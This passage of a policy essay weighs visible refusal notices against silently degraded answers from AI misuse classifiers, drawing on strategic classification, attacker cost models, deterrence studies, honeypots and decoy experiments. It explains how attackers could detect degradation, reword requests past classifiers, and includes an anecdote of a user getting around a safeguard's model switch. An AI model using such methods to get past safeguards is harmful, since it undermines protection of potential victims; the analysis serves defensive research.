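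Openness also benefits the defender. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they improve the defence. Open-source software is the classic example of disclosure that helps defenders much more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws and suggest repairs. Disclosing military plans does the opposite. Disclosing the exact boundary of a misuse classifier would be like disclosing military plans, because it would be very useful to attackers and hardly any of the outsiders who studied it could repair it. A notice that the classifier has acted also helps attackers, but it improves the defence as well. The forum essay credits much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers to users who complained about such notices.

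Swire's scheme doesn't quantify any of this. In a discussion on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attempt, and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

### What secrecy costs in strategic classification

Machine learning researchers have a mathematical model, called strategic classification, of how people adapt to a rule. A rule-setter, such as a bank, announces a rule for approving or rejecting people based on their features, such as how many credit cards they hold. The people then change their features to win approval, whether or not they will repay a loan. The rule-setter expects this and chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once people have adapted.

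The rule *f* gives each person +1 for approval or −1 for rejection. Changing features from *x* to *u* subtracts *c*(*x*, *u*) from that person's payoff, so they pick the *u* that maximises *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*). Approval is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person will adapt if some change with *c*(*x*, *u*) below 2 would win approval. The rule's error is the share of people it gets wrong once everyone has adapted.

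Early work assumed that people know the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the rule-setter keeps it secret and people have to infer it from examples, such as which of their friends got loans. They define the "price of opacity" as the rule's error when people adapt to the version they inferred, minus its error when they adapt to the real rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy has made the rule less accurate.

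A small mistake in *f̂* can make the bank wrong about many more applicants. Suppose applicants have a score that follows a standard bell curve, everyone above 0 deserves a loan, and applicants find a loan worth raising their scores by up to 2 points. The bank therefore sets the bar at 2. If the bar is public, the deserving applicants below it all raise their scores to exactly 2, the undeserving would need to raise theirs too far, and the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose the bar is secret and everybody believes it is 1.9. Only 0.6% of the original population scores between the two bars. But the deserving applicants below 1.9 raise their scores only that far, so the bank rejects every deserving applicant who started below 2, or about 48% of the population. If everybody had guessed 2.1 instead, the bank would have wrongly rejected only about 4%.

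Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy reduces accuracy if the share of people whose outcome changes because they don't know the rule is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule gets 5% of people wrong. Secrecy can correct at most those 5%, so if it changes the outcome for more than 10% of people, it must turn more right decisions into wrong ones than the other way round. Secrecy can sometimes reduce accuracy even when it changes fewer outcomes than this, but it can also improve accuracy. In one of their simulations, with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, it did so however many examples people saw.

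They also tested the idea on 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had few examples to learn from, their ignorance lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and even with 4,096 examples it lowered it by about 4. The applicants' adaptation was simulated, and the "right" answers were the site's own risk grades rather than records of who repaid.

In the case studies, hiding the rule harmed a loan applicant who would have been approved by reporting honest figures. Nearly all of the applicant's contacts on the site had been refused, so the applicant guessed wrongly about the rule, changed the figures and was refused too. Similarly, a security researcher who doesn't know why an innocent request was blocked could reword it in a way that makes it look worse.

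Ghalme and colleagues conclude that firms have their own reason to be transparent. Their result gives much weaker support for transparency about misuse classifiers, because they also prove that, under a given rule, everyone whose outcome changes under secrecy goes from approval to rejection. In their model, then, secrecy reduces accuracy only by rejecting people who deserved approval, while the undeserving do no better and sometimes worse. A bank that weighs wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equally should care about the total number of errors. But a provider guarding against biological weapons may accept many wrongly blocked students to stop one attacker, so secrecy could be worthwhile for that provider even when it greatly reduces overall accuracy.

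The model differs from an AI service in other ways too. Most users of an AI service never think about its classifiers and don't adapt to them, so secrecy should do less harm there than it did with the simulated borrowers. The model also assumes that the rule-setter doesn't know what people believe about the rule. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the rule-setter could learn a suitable rule again. An AI provider is somewhere in between, since it can read many of the rewordings that people try. The borrowers also adapt only once, from examples they already have, whereas a person probing a chatbot can send a request, see what happens and send another. Ghalme and colleagues quote an earlier warning by Hardt and others that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Outsiders learn faster when they can see those decisions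 clearly.

### What a visible verdict is worth

Suppose one attempt in 50 gets past a classifier, and each attempt costs the attacker $0.10. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 50 on average. With a visible defence, the attacker sees a notice after every failure, so finding a wording that works costs about $5. The attacker may then pay an expert $20 to confirm that the answer is correct, which brings the total to $25.

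Now suppose the provider hides the failures by giving a weaker answer that looks normal. The attacker can't tell which of the 50 answers is the good one, and has to pay the expert to check each one until it turns up. This costs an average of 50 × $20.10, or $1,005. Removing the notice has made the attack 40 times as expensive, with the same model and classifier.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *a* to make, and that checking whether an answer is correct and complete costs *v*, the verification cost. An attacker then spends about *a*/*p* + *v* to get past a visible defence and about (*a* + *v*)/*p* to get past a hidden one. The table keeps *p* at 1 in 50 and *a* at $0.10.

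| Verification cost per answer | Example | Average cost, visible defence | Average cost, hidden defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | Running a short program | $5.01 | $5.50 |
| $1 | A quick look by a competent person | $6 | $55 |
| $20 | An expert's review | $25 | $1,005 |
| $2,000 | A laboratory test | $2,005 | $100,005 |

In the first row, hiding the defence gives almost no advantage, because an attacker who wants working code can run each answer and discard the ones that fail. In the last row, time can matter as much as money. If each check took two weeks and the attacker could do only one at a time, 50 checks would take almost two years.

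Not every cybersecurity result is easy to check, though. The essay on Fable 5 raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards in cybersecurity too, and describes a hypothetical model that reports only trivial flaws in a target, or none. An attacker can run a program to see whether an exploit works, but that won't show whether a better model would have found a flaw where this one found nothing. An attacker who gets an empty report has to search again by other means or move on.

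The example favours hidden defences by assuming that attackers send every answer to an expert. They could have another AI model sort the answers first. If it did so reliably for $0.50 per answer, the hidden defence would cost them about $30 plus a final expert check. As models get better at judging technical work, verification costs should fall for everyone, including attackers.

In another respect it understates the value of a notice, because it assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. If the first 20 refusals taught them enough to raise the success rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, they would need about ten more attempts instead of 50. They can learn from hidden failures too, but only after extra work to find out which attempts failed. The UK AI Security Institute has found that knowing whether a classifier flagged a request helps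 attackers get past it, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

Users who mean no harm exploit the same feedback. One commenter on the essay asked Fable 5 for help organising a search for software bugs and got a notice that the request had gone to a weaker model for cybersecurity reasons. The commenter opened a new conversation, explained what had happened and got full help from Fable 5. Without the notice, the commenter would have had less reason to try again.

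A provider can also make attempts against a visible defence more expensive. Suppose each refusal carries a 5% chance that the provider closes the account, and a replacement costs $50. An attacker who needs 50 attempts will be refused 49 times and lose between two and three accounts on average, which raises the cost of the search from $5 to about $127. That is still much less than $1,005, but the customer is still told about a refusal. For an attacker who can run the code, the account closures add far more to the cost than hiding the verdict would.

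### Can attackers tell that an answer has been weakened?

The commenter who raised the charge of obscurity expected well-resourced attackers to detect silent degradation within hours. They could collect answers to requests that almost certainly trigger the safeguard, use those as samples of degraded work, and then look for wordings that produce something better. They would treat any answer no better than the samples as a refusal. On this view, China's laboratories would soon be able to tell when an answer had been degraded, and the safeguard would keep fooling only ordinary people without the time or expertise to test it.

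Another commenter replied that attackers who had never seen Fable 5's undegraded research might not recognise it. A laboratory can measure that one answer is better than another, but it can't easily know whether the better one is the model's best or just a less weakened version. This doubt may also lead attackers to give up. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that the model can do a task, and that if it can, each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of getting through. After 50 failures, the attacker should think there is only about a 27% chance that the model can do the task, and after 100, about 12%. A refusal notice removes part of this doubt, because it shows that the classifier stopped the attempt.

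Users may or may not notice when another model takes over. One commenter learned only from a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over checking some mathematics in a machine-learning paper, because the quality was so high. The commenter with the bug search noticed at once, because Opus didn't recognise a technical term that Fable 5 understood. These are single cases, and both involved a switch to another model rather than the hidden methods that Anthropic had planned for AI research.

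An attacker needs more comparisons to detect a smaller gap in performance. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 at writing browser exploits was so large that a few trials would expose it. But suppose a safeguard lowers the success rate on some task from 60% to 50%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an attacker would need about 390 answers with the safeguard and 390 without it. Checking them all would cost more than $15,000 at $20 each, but less than $100 at a cent each. A provider can make degradation harder to notice by making it milder, but then the attacker still gets most of the help.

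Attackers who already have a good way to measure a model's performance need fewer comparisons. The sceptical commenter suggested a numerically scored problem on which the attacker's own laboratory has privately beaten the best published result. Rival AI developers, whom the June safeguard targeted, are likely to have such problems. They may also find published test results for the full model, though the essay's commenters worried that a company could explain away a disappointing score by saying its safeguards had been active.

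Natural variation in the model's work makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether answers have been degraded. If Fable 5 produces a brilliant idea only occasionally and the safeguard prevents it from doing so, most degraded answers will look the same as most normal ones. The attacker can ask more often, but the provider can notice a long run of suspicious requests. Those requests stand out less if honest users also repeat their questions. Anyone who knows that the model is brilliant one time in ten has a good reason to ask the same question 20 or 30 times and keep the best answer.

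Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published research is most useful to attackers of middling ability, who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it. Refusal notices are probably most useful to the same group, since novices may not know how to use them and state laboratories can often do without them. A hidden response should most hinder attackers who are skilled enough to learn from a refusal but can't judge the answer they get instead.

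## Does announcing a defence deter misuse?

A refusal notice helps an attacker who intends to keep trying, but it might persuade someone else to stop, and a published warning might keep others from starting. If announcements discourage enough people, they could be worth the information they give away. Nearly all the evidence about deterrence comes from outside AI, from studies of car thieves, hackers and young people who pay to disconnect each other from online games.

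### How deterrence works

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they make other economic choices, by weighing gains against losses. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) traces modern deterrence research back to this idea. Suppose someone would gain *g* from a crime and expects a penalty *F* with probability *p*. If they care only about the average outcome, they go ahead when *g* is greater than *p* × *F*. A fraudster who expects to make $1,000 and sees a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty faces an average loss of $500, so the fraud looks worthwhile. Doubling either the chance or the penalty would reduce the expected profit to zero.

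In this simple version, it makes no difference whether the authorities raise the chance of getting caught or the severity of the punishment. In practice, criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught matters more. People may give little weight to a sentence that could come years later, and getting caught harms them in other ways, such as losing a job, even if the sentence is light.

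Announcements matter because the formula depends on the offender's own estimate of the chance of being caught. A secret patrol can catch offenders, but it can't discourage them until word spreads. Announcing a patrol that doesn't exist can discourage people for a while, until they notice that nobody is being caught.

Punishment can stop people from offending again, either by making them fear another penalty or by leaving them unable to offend. It can also discourage other people from offending, which is called general deterrence. When an AI company closes an account, it doesn't necessarily stop the owner from misusing AI again, and the ban deters other people only if they hear about it.

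Some offenders respond to a threat by committing fewer offences or taking more care to avoid being caught, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. Howell and colleagues cite research on crack dealers who learned to suspect an undercover operation when a familiar customer brought along a stranger or suddenly wanted to buy much more than usual. A warning does some good if it leads a scammer to send half as many requests to a chatbot, but it only makes the scam harder to detect if the scammer spreads the same requests over twice as many accounts.

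### The hidden tracker that protected other people's cars

A visible lock may protect one car by sending the thief to the next. LoJack, which went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in one of many places inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so it can't deter a thief from stealing a particular car. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) asked whether it deterred car theft in general.

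The study covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people, from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about it. Because LoJack reached different cities in different years, the researchers could examine how theft changed when it arrived, while controlling for the local economy, policing and the age of the population. Comparing theft levels between cities would have been misleading, because LoJack tended to go to cities that already had more theft.

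NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, estimates that every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevent one theft a year. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people and 50,000 cars, if 2% of the cars had LoJack, the typical share after five years according to the slides, those 1,000 devices would prevent about 333 thefts a year. The LoJack cities averaged 1.8 thefts a year per 100 residents, so this city would otherwise have had about 1,800, and the devices would have prevented nearly a fifth of them.

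Car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles, but these figures also reflect everything else that changed in those years. The estimate of one theft prevented per three devices is more careful. Ayres and Levitt also found that other crimes barely changed, so the drop is unlikely to be explained by a general fall in crime or by thieves switching to other offences.

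So few devices could have such an effect because some thieves steal a lot of cars. If 3% of cars have LoJack, somebody who steals a single car will probably get away with it. But a "chop shop", a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts, may handle 50 cars a year. The chance that at least one of them has LoJack is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, and with 100 cars it rises to 95%. One is enough to lead the police to the workshop, and in Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. Some of the fall in theft must therefore have come from putting professionals out of business rather than deterring them.

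Thieves could know that LoJack existed but not which cars had it, so it was announced but unsignalled, like much of the account monitoring that AI companies do. Every car owner in the area gained from the thieves' uncertainty, and buyers of the device got less than 10% of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt concluded that people would buy too few of the devices. An AI company might underinvest in hidden monitoring for the same reason, since much of the benefit goes to other companies and potential victims.

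In Mexico, thieves did know which cars had the device. Ford installed LoJack in certain models in four states from 2001, and its dealers publicised it in a sustained campaign. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to estimate the effect on thefts of those models and other cars. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without LoJack, so 18% of the reduction was theft displaced to those states. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models, perhaps because buyers of stolen parts wanted parts for particular cars.

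Advertising the device in Mexico still prevented about 97 thefts a year on balance, but it made some unprotected cars more likely to be stolen. In the United States, hiding the device made unprotected cars safer.

### Whether to reveal where enforcement is

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, examined a similar choice in theory. Suppose the police can cover 10% of the roads. If they keep their locations secret, a speeder on any road faces a tenth of the fine on average. If they announce their locations, a speeder faces the full fine on the policed roads and no fine on the others.

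| Fine | Average penalty on each road, locations secret | Where drivers slow down, locations secret | Where drivers slow down, locations announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | Everywhere | On the policed 10% |
| 150 | 15 | Nowhere | On the policed 10% |
| 15 | 1.50 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

With a fine of 300, secrecy is much better, because the average penalty of 30 exceeds the gain of 20 from speeding on every road. With a fine of 150, the average penalty is only 15, so under secrecy everyone speeds everywhere, and the police would do better to announce where they are and protect at least those roads. The average penalty equals the gain when the fine is 200. If the fine is below 20, neither policy works, because drivers gain from speeding even when they are certain to be fined.

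Only the locations are secret. Drivers have to know the size of the fine and that the police cover a tenth of the roads, or the average penalty won't influence them.

Drivers gain different amounts from speeding. With a fine of 150, secrecy deters drivers who gain less than 15, on every road. Announcing deters those who gain less than 150, but only on a tenth of the roads. Suppose 90% of drivers gain less than 150. If 30% gain less than 15, secrecy prevents 30% of the speeding and announcing prevents 9%. If only 2% gain less than 15, secrecy prevents 2% and announcing still prevents 9%. Secrecy therefore works better against casual offenders, who gain little, and announcing works better against more determined ones, because it concentrates the threat on fewer roads.

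Lazear, who was mainly interested in schools, argued that a teacher should tell students who find learning hard exactly what a test will cover, because they may give up if it could cover anything. Students who learn easily will study more widely if they have to guess. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) observed that police forces also concentrate and announce enforcement, in publicised crackdowns such as sobriety checkpoints. Lazear's example shows that such announcements can make sense even when they fool nobody, though criminologists sometimes explain crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk.

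The example leaves out displacement, though. If drivers can take another road to the same place, announcing the patrols just moves the speeding to that road. For an AI company, this makes some announcements safer than others. If a company says that it screens every request about dangerous pathogens, someone who wants to make a biological weapon can't get the same help by asking about something else. But if the company reveals which wordings it screens, that person can choose different ones.

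### Warning banners for hackers

Researchers at the University of Maryland tested warnings on people who were already breaking the law. They connected decoy computers to the internet for people to attack, and set them to let an intruder in only after enough password guesses. Each time an intruder got in, the computer decided at random whether to show a warning banner. The banner said that unauthorised use could bring civil and criminal penalties, and that the institution was monitoring the system and might give evidence to the police. Intruders could use the computer for 30 days.

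*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two of these experiments. The first covered 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and the second covered 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. On repeat visits, its effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection, which may have been more useful to the intruders.

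CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programmes, gives a slightly different count of 971 intrusions for the first experiment. By its figures, the 42 computers with a banner had about 12 intrusions each and the 44 without one had about 10, so there was no sign that the banner kept people away.

A 2015 follow-up by Wilson and colleagues is closer to the choice that AI companies face because it tested watching intruders separately from telling them they were being watched. The researchers randomly assigned 660 computers to four groups, which had a surveillance banner only, surveillance software only, both, or neither. Over seven months, the computers recorded 2,942 intrusions, and intruders typed commands in 1,318 of them. According to CrimeSolutions, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or whether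 they returned. Howell and colleagues describe the same study more favourably, reporting that the banner made commands less likely during longer first visits and during later visits. Effects that appear only in some kinds of visit are weaker evidence than an effect across all visits.

In a third study, Testa and colleagues (2017) examined whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions reports that warning banners had no significant effect on either, and rates them "Ineffective" based on all three studies.

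The wording of a warning may affect whether it deters intruders. At a Chinese university, 295 decoy computers showed intruders a banner with an appeal to conscience, a legal threat or a vague threat, or no banner at all. An early analysis found that intruders typed fewer commands after the appeal to conscience, but more after either threat. Howell and colleagues later used the same data to test whether the threats made intruders quicker to check if anyone was watching. Only one of the 36 combinations of banner and behaviour they tested was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two at a 5% threshold.

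Warnings may still work on hackers despite these null results. Some intruders on the Chinese network may not have been able to read the banner, and automated attack programs would have ignored it everywhere. The people who did read it had already spent effort getting in, and then nothing happened to them. Howell and colleagues also note that offline warnings have reduced tax evasion and unsafe driving but not prostitution. Warnings about pickpockets seem to have made matters worse.

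### Police adverts and website seizures

More encouraging evidence comes from warnings to people who haven't started yet. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are young and often attack rival players of online games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

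In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the results of the adverts with a network of decoy machines that recorded attacks when booters tried to bounce traffic off them. They set the number of attacks in June 2016 to 100 for both the UK and the US and compared the trends. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, so growth in the UK had stopped. Growth resumed there a couple of months after the campaign ended.

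This wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else could have affected the UK at the same time. A British court sentenced a teenager for crimes connected to a large booter on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. But Collier and colleagues estimated that the case affected attacks against the UK for only about three weeks, so it can't easily explain a six-month change. They also had to assume that most attackers live in the same country as their victims, because they could see only the victims.

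Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making people more afraid of punishment. Booter users commonly believe that the attacks are harmless and practically legal, and the adverts contradicted this just as newcomers were looking for a service. The adverts probably had little influence on established users. News of prosecutions had no consistent effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the campaign at only a few thousand pounds, but notes that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

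Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia also tested warnings, using a decoy website that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography. They chose at random which visitors saw a warning before they could enter. Fewer men tried to enter after a warning than without one. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the adverts provide, but the researchers couldn't know whether those who turned back found something similar elsewhere.

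Seizing websites reduced attacks more sharply, but not for long. After the FBI took 15 booter domains offline in December 2018, recorded attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. In December 2022 the police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours, mostly under very similar names. The returning sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors, and worldwide attacks fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second wave of police seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks, and all 11 of the seized booters returned.

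The police replaced the seized sites with a warning page, and its visitor records show how people looked for alternatives. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses that reached the page were used to try more than one seized booter. Others didn't notice the seizure. One customer, probably a reseller, had software that was still ordering attacks from a seized site months later. The police also ran decoy booters and later made their existence public to damage trust in the market.

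Enforcement can also provoke attackers. When the Dutch police led the seizure of a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in the US and most of Europe, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues believe this was revenge. They weren't surprised that attacks did not fall significantly in Russia, given its reluctance to extradite suspects.

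### What carries over to AI services

Nobody appears to have published a measurement in 2025 or 2026 of whether warnings or bans deter people from misusing AI. AI companies publish how many accounts they have banned, but those counts don't measure how many people gave up or never tried. Any claim about deterrence in AI is therefore an inference from other fields, which differ from AI services in several ways.

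The usual penalty for misusing a chatbot is weak. Most people who do it risk losing an account, and the police rarely get involved. If a new account costs $50, even a certain ban can't deter anyone who expects to make more than $50 before it comes. This matches the bottom row of the speeding table, where it doesn't matter whether enforcement is secret or announced. State-backed groups have even less to fear, since their own governments protect them from prosecution.

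The threat of a ban is greatest for customers who are easy to identify and depend on the service. A ban can halt work at an ordinary company, as it did for Belo's 60 employees, but barely affects a scammer with thousands of accounts. Checking customers' identities makes a ban harder to escape, so it should strengthen deterrence among those who are checked. However, people who intend to misuse the model have good reason to avoid the check or use somebody else's identity.

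A visible defence can also discourage people without threatening them, by convincing them that their attempts will fail, but this depends on how good the defence is. Many people will stop if the first 50 refusals look final. If rewording the request works on the third try, what they learn from the notice is mostly to reword.

People who do give up on one company's model can often switch to another, and some alternatives have no safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) explains that users of these models can leave out the developer's filters, and that versions with the trained-in refusals removed are already widely available. The strongest Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the best closed models by about six months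 to a year, though the gap is smaller on some tasks. Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers will be able to use AI whatever the big providers do, and that providers can at best force them to pay for their own computing and accept slightly worse results.

That alternative changes Becker's calculation. The expected penalty now has to exceed only the advantage of the company's model over the next best option, not the whole gain from the misuse. The smaller that advantage, the easier it is to drive misusers off the service, but the less they lose by moving. Suppose a scammer can make $100 a day with a leading company's model and $80 with a downloaded one, after paying for computing. An expected penalty of just over $20 a day is enough to drive them away, but it reduces their income by only a fifth. For a harder crime that also earns $100 with the leading model, the downloaded one might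 bring in only $10. The company would then need an expected penalty of more than $90, but would prevent most of the crime if it succeeded.

Open-weight models also limit how far the lesson of LoJack applies. If several AI companies monitor their users without revealing how closely, an attacker can't tell where they are least likely to be caught, and even a company with weak monitoring benefits from that uncertainty. An attacker who runs a downloaded model knows that no provider can see what they do, just as Mexican car thieves knew which states had no trackers. Visible differences between companies have a similar effect, as when Zhipu's employees left Fable 5 for models whose safeguards they considered weaker.

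Casual misusers are the best candidates for deterrence. They have little to gain and may not bother to set up another model. Some may not realise that what they want is illegal, like the young people searching for booters. Someone about to make a fake nude picture of a classmate might stop if told plainly at that moment that it is against the law. Deterring such people would be worthwhile even if committed misusers stayed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the research by Vu and colleagues, says of the booter market that if only committed criminals still used it, "that alone would be a win".

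When misuse runs through software, a person may never see the warning. An API error goes first to a program, which may log it and retry, much as the reseller's software kept sending orders to a seized booter. A warning email to the account's owner is more likely to be noticed, if the address is real.

AI companies could test all this more easily than the police can. A company could randomly assign flagged users to receive a refusal alone, a refusal with a statement of the law, or a refusal with a warning that staff may review their account, and then count how often each group tries again. A fall in flagged requests would be hard to interpret, because people might have stopped, moved to another account or model, or learned to phrase their requests so that the classifier missed them. To tell these apart, the company would need to link new accounts to old ones, check samples of the traffic that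 its classifier had passed, and exchange information with its competitors. It still couldn't detect anyone who had switched to a model running on their own computer.

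## What have honeypots and tarpits shown about deceiving attackers?

The decoy computers that the Maryland researchers used to test warning banners were honeypots. Network defenders have used honeypots and tarpits for decades, so there is more evidence about them than about deception in AI services. That evidence includes a large experiment that separately tested the effects of decoys on attackers and of telling attackers that decoys may be present.

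### Why almost any contact is suspicious

Most security alarms have to pick out an attacker from many customers and employees doing similar things. A honeypot largely avoids this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The owner doesn't give staff its address, and no other software depends on it. Anyone who connects is probably attacking, looking around without permission or making a mistake. The same reasoning applies to honeytokens, also called canaries, which are smaller baits such as a fake password that triggers an alert when somebody tries it.

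Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) traces the idea to a 1986 case. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed an intruder using them to reach military networks. Stoll kept watching instead of locking the intruder out, and later planted fake documents about a missile-defence project. The intruder stayed connected long enough while reading them for telephone engineers to trace the call to West Germany.

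A honeypot's owner has to decide how realistic to make it. A simple one only answers when someone connects, so it reveals little beyond the attempt. A full working computer shows what intruders do, but they might use it to attack somebody else. Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, call the combination of high realism and low risk a long-standing paradox in honeypot design. Language models make realistic honeypots easier to build. Cisco Talos, a security research group, showed that ChatGPT could imitate a Linux computer or a smart fridge from a short description, though it expected that a skilled human wouldn't be fooled for long.

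### Tarpits for worms and web crawlers

In 2001 a worm called Code Red was spreading between web servers by trying internet addresses at random. Tom Liston was using only 20–30% of the addresses on the network he ran, and realised that any traffic to the rest was almost certainly hostile. He turned the unused addresses into a trap, as he explains in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*.

To open an ordinary connection, the caller sends a request, the other computer accepts, and the caller confirms. Liston's program, LaBrea, accepts requests sent to addresses where no computer exists and then ignores almost everything that follows. The caller's software treats the connection as open and waits until it times out. LaBrea needs very little computing power because it sends one short reply and doesn't have to keep track of the connection.

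An early tester of tarpits used a single computer to cover a block of addresses. About six infected machines a minute connected to it, and the tester estimated that each lost about two and a half minutes of attack time. Leonard (2001), in *Right way to gum up CodeRed (I think)*, reported that the LaBrea tarpit could hold each connection for up to 24 minutes. Both figures are users' estimates, and neither user measured whether the worm spread more slowly across the internet.

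Other network engineers saw the weakness at once. Meyer (2001), in *LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, quotes Patrick Greenwell's dismissive reaction to the release, which predicted that attackers would simply add a timeout. An attacker whose program gives up after five seconds loses five seconds per trap instead of 24 minutes. Attackers can't easily add a timeout to copies of a worm that are already spreading, but those who update their tools can limit how much a tarpit delays them.

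Website owners have revived the tarpit against crawlers, programs that copy web pages, often to train AI models. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said in March 2025 that AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of the total. It had found that blocking a crawler prompts its operator to try something else. Its tool AI Labyrinth instead adds hidden links to the pages it serves to suspected crawlers. The links lead to a network of AI-generated pages that are accurate but unrelated to the website. Cloudflare generates these pages in advance to keep the site fast, and asks search engines not to list them.

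AI Labyrinth is also a honeypot. Cloudflare reasons that no human would follow four links into a maze of irrelevant text, so it adds any visitor that does so to its list of known bots. Cloudflare has publicly announced the maze but doesn't tell crawlers when they are inside it. At launch, Cloudflare gave no figures for how much time crawlers had wasted in the maze or how many new ones it had caught.

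Nepenthes and Iocaine are similar tools from independent programmers. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Iocaine's developer also wants to spoil the training data of crawlers that ignore a website's rules. United Nations University notes that OpenAI's crawler has reportedly escaped from Nepenthes, so the larger AI companies may already have something like a timeout that gets their crawlers out of tarpits.

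A maze costs the defender money too. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* quotes Simon Wistow, co-founder of the web services company Fastly, as saying that a crawler that fails to leave might read 20 million pages in five days. The site's owner would be paying to serve about 46 pages a second. Wistow thinks this can still be worthwhile for a large site if it makes copying unprofitable. Frederick Jahn, who builds AI products, told Digiday that the mazes are something of a gimmick, because the stealthiest crawlers pass for human visitors and never encounter them.

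### Telling professional attackers about decoys

Many defenders assume a decoy has to be secret to work. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a US government researcher, first tested this assumption on a team of three professional penetration testers. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how the team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

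During the first attack, the testers didn't know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks, and when those attacks failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools. Before the second attack, the researchers told them about the decoys. The testers became more cautious but no better at avoiding them. Before the third attack, the researchers removed the decoys but said they were still there. The testers spent a long time looking for them, confidently identified some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that the decoys were gone.

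The fourth time, the researchers gave the testers the decoy system's user guide. The testers then knew what triggered alerts and could avoid setting them off, but only by using slower, older methods.

This could only be a pilot because it had just three participants, who learned something each time. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the main experiment, which was designed to vary the decoys and the information given to participants independently. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 professional testers.

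Each tester spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half of the testers, chosen at random, the network also had 50 decoys. The decoys looked real in scans, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told about half of the testers in each group, both with and without decoys, "There may be deception on the network."

| Average per person, unless stated | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
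|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks they reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for attacks on real machines with EternalBlue | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Decoys they chose as targets in their main attack tool | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Number of testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

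EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had left several machines open to it.

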